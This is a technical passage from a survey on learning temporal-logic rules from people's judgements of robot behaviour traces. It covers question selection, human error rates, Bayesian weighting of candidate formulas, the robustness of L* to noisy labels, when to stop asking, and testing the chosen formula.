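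These extra questions would be unnecessary if people answered perfectly, but the success rates suggest that they don't. Any wrong answer counts as a vote against the target, because the user has either rejected a trace that the target accepts or accepted one that it rejects. The target therefore survives only if at most one wrong answer is left uncorrected. If mistakes were independent, a success rate of 68% after 14 judgements would mean that about one answer in twelve was wrong. The error rate would be about one in eight for the rule about red going off for good (38% success after 16 judgements) and one in six for the red-and-blue rule (62% after 8).

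These are rough estimates, because people's mistakes are probably not independent. For example, someone who overlooks the words "zero or more" will reject every trace in which red never comes on. The estimates still give an idea of the risk of deleting candidates after a single answer. If one answer in ten is wrong, a series of 20 answers has only a 12% chance of containing no mistakes.

The LTL session took about half an hour on average, including the tutorial and practice traces. Prasad and colleagues do not report how long the judgements took, since crowdworkers may do other things in between. Each person in the table-setting study judged only three behaviours, but had to wait for a robot to perform them.

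### Is the most informative question worth finding?

Prasad and colleagues deliberately do not search for the question with the highest information gain, mainly because people's intentions are somewhat elastic and their judgements imperfect. A mathematically optimal question may therefore be little better than a reasonably good one. They also want PICK to respond quickly. The current version spends at most about one second looking for the next examples, because a longer wait would interrupt the user's train of thought.

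They also argue that an example can separate the candidates well and still mean little to the user. For dates, the string 10-10-2012 may be an excellent choice mathematically, but it doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first, as 22-04-2012 does. PICK therefore adds examples generated by the language model to those it computes.

However, a learner can include a model of people's mistakes when it calculates information gain, rather than assume perfect answers. This changes the choice of question only if some traces are harder to judge than others. Learners still lack a good estimate of how often people misjudge each kind of trace. The team has published its participants' answers, which others could use to start estimating these error rates.

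A learner can still choose traces by information gain under the time limit, by scoring whatever traces it finds within a second and showing the best of them. Stopping early would rarely lose much information, since a somewhat uneven split is nearly as informative as an even one. Prasad and colleagues did not compare this approach with their own on real users, so it is unclear how many judgements it would save.

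In an early use of computed questions, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried in 1992 to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by having people classify images that an algorithm had constructed. As Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, a typical image was a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed. The algorithm was searching for the boundary between the two digits, and people are least consistent near the boundary of a concept.

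Distinguishing traces also lie near a boundary, though most are much easier to read than a blur. Anyone can see that a robot has picked up two objects and made one delivery, but the user may never have considered whether this is acceptable, or whether a pickup and a delivery may happen in the same step, as in {p,d}. A forced answer to such a question may be little better than random, and a learner that deletes formulas immediately will treat it as a firm decision. Angluin and colleagues study teachers who can answer "I don't know" instead. In one version of their model, the learner's final answer counts as correct if it is right about everything except the cases the teacher couldn't decide, since it hardly matters how a program classifies a blur that no person can classify.

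### Quick to answer, slow to ask

People seldom ask about whole behaviours when they choose their own questions. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) showed 12 people two video demonstrations of each of four tasks and let them question the experimenter about the tasks. Each person asked about 41 questions, and most of the questions could be answered with yes or no. Of all the questions, 82% concerned a particular feature of the task, such as whether the circle on top has to be green. Only 14% were about whether an action or a complete attempt was right, and 4% were requests to see something done.

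Cakmak and Thomaz then had 18 people teach a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. For each skill, the robot asked two prepared questions of one type. It either performed a movement and asked whether that was right, requested a demonstration from a new starting position, or asked about a feature, such as whether it could pour from different heights. Thirteen participants thought the feature questions were the smartest. Ten found the questions about performed movements easiest to answer, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant.

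| Type of question | Robot's time to ask | Person's time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this movement right? | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Please demonstrate from here | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
| Does this feature matter? | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

Participants spent over 80% of the time for a judgement watching the robot. Feature questions took about as long in total, partly because some participants needed to hear the question again. Each type of question was paired with a different skill, so some of the differences between question types may come from the skills.

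A feature question about the delivery task might be "May the robot pick up a second object before it delivers the first?" A single answer would decide between C and D, so the user would not need to judge one trace after another. But English can be ambiguous, as the instructions in the earlier translation tests were. In the first experiment, people used a gesture or an action to show what they meant in 59% of their feature questions. A learner could likewise show {p};{p};{d} while it asks. Nobody in these studies tried this with temporal rules.

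Cakmak and Thomaz also suggest that the robot could pause after each part of a movement and ask whether it has been correct so far. This would help locate a mistake, which a rejection of the whole behaviour does not. For temporal rules, the robot would have to word the question carefully. Under D, {p} is unacceptable if the behaviour ends there, but it is correct so far because a delivery can still follow. After {p};{p}, the robot can no longer satisfy D, so a user who objects then has shown which step broke the rule and need not watch the rest.

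Cakmak et al. (2010) found in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* that people preferred teaching a robot that asked questions to teaching one that only received examples, and considered the robot that asked questions more intelligent and easier to teach. But Cakmak and Thomaz report from their earlier work that people sometimes ignored questions they thought were bad, and did not enjoy a constant stream of questions.

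### Showing a trace so that people can judge it

Pictures are a better choice than symbols. In one round of *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues wrote each trace as a row of sets of letters, and 13 of the 57 students gave answers that showed confusion about the notation. Later rounds used pictures with arrows between them, showing the lights in one round and a locomotive in another. The participants and some of the questions also changed, so the study does not measure how much the pictures helped.

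For finite traces, the display should also make clear that the behaviour has ended. The trace {p} breaks rule B only because the robot stops after the pickup. A user who thinks the robot has only paused may accept the trace, expecting the delivery to follow. A final frame marked "finished" would prevent this misunderstanding, although none of these studies tested one.

Short traces are sensible, especially when a robot has to act them out. Prasad and colleagues report that two or three states are enough to separate even the large LTL formulas in their study, but they did not test how trace length affects accuracy. The shortest trace is not always the clearest. For example, {p,d} has only one step, but two events happen in it at once. When possible, the learner should use a slightly longer trace in which the events happen one at a time.

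PICK shows traces in pairs because psychologists have found that people notice subtle differences more easily when they see similar examples side by side. A good pair for C and D would be {p};{d};{p};{d} and {p};{p};{d};{d}, which both contain two pickups and two deliveries and differ only in their order. PICK does not guarantee pairs this closely matched, but for regular expressions it can highlight the characters that differ. All of its studies used pairs, so they did not test whether pairs work better than single traces.

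One of the few choices the team tested was whether to show the candidate formulas. For regular expressions and access-control policies, hiding the candidates made no significant difference to accuracy. Yet in each of the two regular-expression groups that used PICK, 44 of 50 participants found it useful to see them. Everyone in the LTL study worked without formulas, so it offers no comparison for temporal rules. Because so many people misread LTL, it seems best to hide the formulas at first and let users open the list if they want to.

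An "unsure" button and the chance to revise earlier answers are both worth including. Participants used the button, and a few changed their answers, but the team did not test a version without these features. PICK lets the user return later to a trace marked "unsure". If the trace can really occur, the learner should ask about it again before choosing a formula, since otherwise the user may not notice whether the chosen formula allows it.

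## Coping with wrong answers and deciding when to stop

A learner that deletes every formula an answer contradicts cannot recover from a wrong answer. Suppose the user wants D, which requires delivery at a later step than pickup, but overlooks the timing and accepts {p,d}. The learner deletes C and D. It next asks about {}, which the user correctly accepts, leaving only B. B fits both answers, so the learner returns it without detecting the mistake. Because A and B both accept {p};{p};{d}, the learner never asks about that trace, which the user would have rejected.

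Any wrong answer eliminates the target in this way. Roy and Huang's learner needed about 16 labels on free traces. If one answer in 20 were wrong, independently of the others, the learner would still have the target after 16 labels only 44% of the time. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels to future work.

### Votes and weights

A simple remedy is to delete a formula only after several answers have counted against it. PICK uses a threshold of two. If one answer in 20 is wrong, the target survives 16 answers 81% of the time, compared with 44% under strict elimination. But the learner also needs two answers against every rival, so it has to ask more questions and will get more wrong answers. If it needs 32 answers instead of 16, the target survives only 52% of the time, which is little better than strict elimination with 16. A fixed threshold therefore works best when the list of candidates is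 short.

A Bayesian learner keeps every candidate formula. After each answer, it multiplies a formula's probability by 1 − ε if the formula agrees with the answer and by ε if it does not, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An "unsure" answer leaves the probabilities unchanged. The table shows the delivery example with equal starting probabilities and an error rate of 10%. The user rejects {p,d}, then rejects {p};{p};{d} twice.

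| Formula | Start | After rejecting {p,d} | After rejecting {p};{p};{d} | After rejecting it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.098 | 0.012 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.880 | 0.985 |

The 0.880 is D's product divided by the sum of all four products. The products are 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 each for A and B, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for C, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for D. They add up to 0.92, and 0.81/0.92 ≈ 0.880.

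With this method, the mistake from the opening example does much less harm. After the user wrongly accepts {p,d} and correctly accepts {}, B has a probability of 0.75 and D has 0.08. The most informative question is now {p,d} again, because A and B accept it while C and D reject it. If the user rejects it this time and then rejects {p};{p};{d}, D's probability rises to 0.81. A wrong answer to a question that separates D from a rival divides D's odds against that rival by nine, and a right answer to such a question multiplies them by nine, so one extra right answer undoes each mistake.

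When the starting probabilities are equal, the most probable formula is the one that contradicts the fewest answers. A solver can look for such a formula without listing all the candidates. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) does this for a fixed set of labelled traces with a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many constraints as possible. The method accepts a formula that misclassifies up to a chosen share of the traces, such as 5% or 10%.

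The weights are only as accurate as the assumed error rate. If the assumed rate is 1% but the user is wrong 10% of the time, D's probability after the first two rejections is 0.99 instead of 0.88, and the learner may stop too soon.

### How many more questions mistakes cost

Researchers have worked out the cost of wrong answers for binary search, where every question can split the remaining possibilities evenly. With N possibilities and independent mistakes, the number of questions is roughly

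log₂ N / (1 − h(ε)),

as *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) explains. The denominator is the information gain of an evenly split question, as calculated earlier. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no method can do substantially better on large problems. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes methods that come close, needing extra questions that depend on how certain the learner has to be.

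With an error rate of 10%, a search among a million formulas takes about 38 answers instead of 20, not counting those extra questions. If the user is right only 60% of the time, 34 answers provide as much information as one reliable answer. These figures are optimistic for temporal rules, because a question that splits the candidates evenly is not always available.

Repeating every question and taking the majority answer is easier to program, but requires far more answers. To make all 20 majority answers right about 95% of the time at the same error rate, the learner has to ask each question seven times, for a total of 140 answers. This is wasteful because the learner repeats questions whose answers hardly matter as often as those that decide the result. Each question also needs more repetitions as the number of questions grows, since one wrong majority is enough to spoil the outcome. *On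 the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) compares the two approaches for basic tasks with K unknown values. The number of answers needed grows with K log(K/δ) for plain repetition and with K log(1/δ) for an adaptive method, where δ is the allowed chance of failure.

### Asking the same person twice

All these calculations assume independent noise, meaning that each answer has a fresh chance of being wrong. *Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise* (Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman, 2001) contrasts this with persistent noise, where a question that gets a wrong answer once gets the same wrong answer every time. Repeating a question therefore helps only when the noise is independent. Jackson and colleagues consider persistent noise the more realistic assumption when a learner can choose its own questions. They also point out that it limits how certain any learner can be,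 because the wrong answers might fall on exactly the questions that matter.

When people are asked the same question again, they repeat some mistakes but not others. A slip of the finger will probably not happen twice. But a user who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, and one who has misunderstood the display or the rule will misjudge the trace again. Suppose half of the 10% error rate comes from misunderstandings that always recur. The second rejection of {p};{p};{d} then raises the probability of D from 0.88 to 0.93. The probability would rise to 0.985 if mistakes were independent, and stay at 0.88 if they all recurred.

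The learner can learn more from a different trace that tests the same distinction, such as {p};{p};{d};{d}, which C accepts and D rejects. A user who miscounted the deliveries in the first trace might count them correctly in this one. But a user who misunderstood the rule will probably get both traces wrong. In that case, asking a second person would help, provided both people want the same rule.

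### Finding the answers that conflict

The learner can also look for the mistake. Suppose the user has accepted {p,d} and {} and rejected {p};{p};{d}. None of the four formulas fits all three answers. The answers about {p,d} and {p};{p};{d} are enough to rule out every candidate, because only A and B accept the first trace and only D rejects the second. The learner can show just those two traces again and ask the user to reconsider, which is less work than repeating every question.

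Shah and colleagues' learner, which combines labels with comparisons, can identify conflicting answers. When no automaton of the current size fits the answers, the SAT solver returns an "UNSAT core", a set of constraints that cannot all hold. The user can then correct the conflicting answers, or the learner can drop them. The core is not always as small as possible, but a learner can shrink it by removing one answer at a time and checking whether the rest still conflict. Comparisons can also conflict directly, for example when a user prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, or prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one.

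In their experiment, the program dropped the conflicting answers. As the error rate rose, the learner needed more questions to find the target, a small automaton from a standard benchmark, partly because a conflicting set usually contains correct answers, and the program drops those too. In the delivery example, dropping both answers would lose the correct rejection of {p};{p};{d} along with the mistake.

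A wrong label does not always cause a conflict. Some automaton fits a set of distinct traces no matter how they are labeled, so a learner that tries larger automata when the small ones fail may build the mistake into its result.

*Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) addresses software that gives different outputs to the same input, for example because of a noisy connection. Learners such as L* usually repeat each query and take the majority answer, but they have to start again if a wrong answer still gets through. Ferreira and colleagues' system stores the answers separately from the automaton. When a new answer contradicts an old one, the system replaces the old answer and rebuilds the automaton from the stored answers, without repeating the other queries.

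Their method succeeded in 95.5% of runs on 36 models of real systems, compared with 79.5% for the usual approach. It often needed fewer repetitions, although both methods repeated each test at least five times, which no person would tolerate. A formula learner can do the same, as PICK does, by keeping every label and every eliminated formula.

### L* with persistent mistakes

L* performs badly when wrong answers persist. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) tested a later version of L* on random automata, using random tests instead of equivalence queries. Each label had a small probability of being wrong, and a wrong label stayed wrong. The table shows how often the learned automaton disagreed with the original on random traces.

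| Wrong labels | Disagreement with the original |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

The learned automaton was more accurate than the labels when fewer than about 0.25% of them were wrong, and less accurate above that rate. With 1% of labels wrong, it made over twelve times as many errors as the teacher. The algorithm assumes every label is correct, so a single wrong one can create a false state or misdirect a transition, which changes the verdict on many other traces.

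These were random mistakes. Ye and colleagues also tested a systematic error, in which the teacher accepted some extra traces according to a counting rule. On average, the learned automaton was further from the original than the faulty teacher was, even when the error affected only a few traces in ten thousand. People's misconceptions are also systematic, and the error rates estimated from the PICK study are far above 0.25%. L* is therefore a poor choice with a human teacher, even if someone solves the problem of equivalence queries.

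### When to stop asking

If the answers are reliable, the learner can stop when all the remaining formulas are equivalent. A Bayesian learner never rules out the other formulas completely, so it needs a threshold, such as a total probability of 95% for one group of equivalent formulas. It should add up the probabilities within each group before checking the threshold, because three ways of writing C could each look unlikely even when C is the most probable rule.

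The learner can stop earlier if the remaining formulas would all lead the robot to do the same thing. All four delivery formulas accept {p};{d}, so a robot that only has to move one object could repeat the demonstration without asking anything. The questions matter once the robot has a reason to do something else, such as picking up two objects to save a trip. Suppose the learner gives C a probability of 0.3 and D 0.7, and a combined trip would save a minute. A robot that avoids combined trips is safe under both rules, but loses an expected 18 seconds each time. If the times Cakmak and Thomaz measured apply here, asking takes about 17 seconds, so it makes little difference for a single trip but soon saves time overall if the task will recur.

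The user may also run out of patience at any time, so the learner should ask its most informative questions first and always have a usable formula ready. If C and D are both still possible when the user leaves, the robot can follow D, because everything that satisfies D also satisfies C. The learner should record that {p};{p};{d} is undecided and ask about it when the robot next has a reason to produce that trace. When neither of two rules is stricter than the other, the robot can look for a plan that satisfies both.

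### Rules that agree only in one environment

A learner that asks only about feasible traces has to stop when none of them separates the remaining formulas. Roy and Huang call two formulas equivalent relative to an environment if no feasible trace satisfies exactly one of them. In their taxi environment, F g ("the passenger is eventually delivered") and F(p ∧ F g) ("the passenger is in the taxi at some point, and is delivered then or later") are equivalent because every delivery requires a pickup. The learner can therefore keep the shorter formula, although the two could differ in other environments, where the one-step trace {g} might be feasible and would satisfy only F g.

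This saves questions and does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose a second taxi starts working in the same area. If it delivers the passenger, F g is satisfied although the first taxi has done nothing. A user who wanted the first taxi to make the delivery would have the wrong rule, even though every answer was correct and the learner completed its search. Similarly, B, C and D are interchangeable for the single-gripper robot from the earlier example, but if someone fits a second gripper, a robot that has stored B may start making one delivery for two pickups.

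In Roy and Huang's experiments, 50 of the 80 environment runs with full comparison returned a formula different from the teacher's, although the two agreed on every feasible trace. Some of these formulas were probably the same rule written differently, but others, like F g, would give different results in other environments.

The learner should therefore store the other surviving formulas and all the labels with its result. When the environment changes, it can search for distinguishing traces again and may need to ask one or two more questions. In the taxi example, it would show the passenger arriving in the other taxi. The same precaution applies if the original model of the environment left out something that can happen.

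### Testing the chosen formula

Once the learner has settled on a formula, it can check it on fresh random traces. Let e be the probability that the formula and the user's intended rule disagree on a random trace. If e is greater than some limit η, a single test agrees with the formula with probability less than 1 − η. The probability that P independent tests all agree is then less than

(1 − η)ᴾ ≤ e^(−ηP),

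where the e on the right is the base of natural logarithms. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for η gives

η = ln(1/δ)/P.

If all P tests agree, the learner can state with confidence 1 − δ that the formula errs on at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of such traces. For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, so 60 tests give an error limit of 5%. That is nearly four times as many labels as learning took on free traces, and nearly five times as many as it took in environments. An error limit of 1% takes 300 tests.

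The learner has to settle on a formula before the tests begin. If a test fails and the learner revises the formula, the revised formula needs a new set of tests. Each set must be larger than the last, because every round is another chance for a wrong formula to pass by luck. With Ye and colleagues' schedule, keeping the same 5% limit and 95% confidence would take 74 tests in the first round, 88 in the second and 102 in the third.

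The calculation also assumes correct labels. If the user is wrong 10% of the time, even a perfect formula has only a 0.2% chance of agreeing with all 60 answers. The learner would have to ask again about each disagreement or allow for some, which takes more labels.

Roy and Huang tested how well such checks find mistakes, using the shortlist version of their learner, which sometimes stops at the wrong formula. On free traces, random tests exposed 38 of the 44 wrong results within 30 tests and all 44 within 60. In environments, they exposed only 3 of 135 within 60 tests and 21 within 300. After 300 tests, they had exposed all 15 wrong results in the key-and-door grids, but only 6 of 105 in the office environment and none of 15 in the taxi environment.

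The tests missed wrong formulas because their traces came from a robot acting at random, which seldom does anything relevant to the rule. Suppose the rule is to fetch coffee and then go to the office, and the learner returns a formula that no feasible trace can satisfy. A robot wandering at random rarely completes the task, so the rule and the formula both reject nearly every trace. Roy and Huang estimated over 20,000 random runs that the wrong formulas that passed disagreed with the rule at most 0.2% of the time. At that rate, 60 tests have at most an 11% chance of finding a mistake.

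The bound held, since these formulas erred on fewer than 5% of random traces. But a trained robot aims for behaviour that its formula accepts, and random tests may hardly ever produce that behaviour. In the coffee example, the robot would have no behaviour to aim for.

Comparing the formula with every rival takes only a few more questions than using the shortlist, and it uses the user's time much better than random tests do. Showing the user some of the trained robot's own behaviour can also help, because it reveals a rule that is too permissive if the robot does something the rule should have forbidden. It will not reveal a rule that is too strict, as with the table-setting robot. To find such a rule, the learner has to show the user behaviour that its formula forbids and a slightly looser one allows.

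### Signs that something has gone wrong

If no candidates are left, either the user made a mistake or the list never contained the right rule. The answers alone cannot show which. Take the user who accepted {p,d} and {} and rejected {p};{p};{d}. This could be someone who wants D and misjudged {p,d}. It could also be someone who wants each pickup followed by a delivery, either in the same step or later with no other pickup in between:

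G(p → (d ∨ X(¬p U d))).

This rule fits all three answers, but it has size 9, compared with 7 for D, so a search limited to smaller formulas would miss it. The learner should first ask the user to recheck the two conflicting traces. If the user stands by both answers, the learner should look for more candidates.

A Bayesian learner never runs out of candidates, so it can fail to detect that the right formula is missing. Its probabilities always add up to 1, so one formula can have a high probability just because the others fit even worse. The learner should also count how many answers its leading formula contradicts. If the user is wrong 10% of the time and the formula is right, the chance that the formula contradicts five or more of 16 answers is less than 2%. A count that high suggests that the right formula is not among the candidates, or that the user finds the questions harder than the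 10% error rate implies.

The hardest failure to notice occurs when the learner selects a formula only because the user's answers eliminated the others. For example, it may select C when the user wants D but D is not on the list. Before returning C, the learner can change small parts of it and ask about traces on which the original and changed formulas disagree. Replacing F d in C with ¬p U d gives D, and the two formulas disagree on the trace {p};{p};{d}. When the user rejects this trace, the learner replaces C with D.
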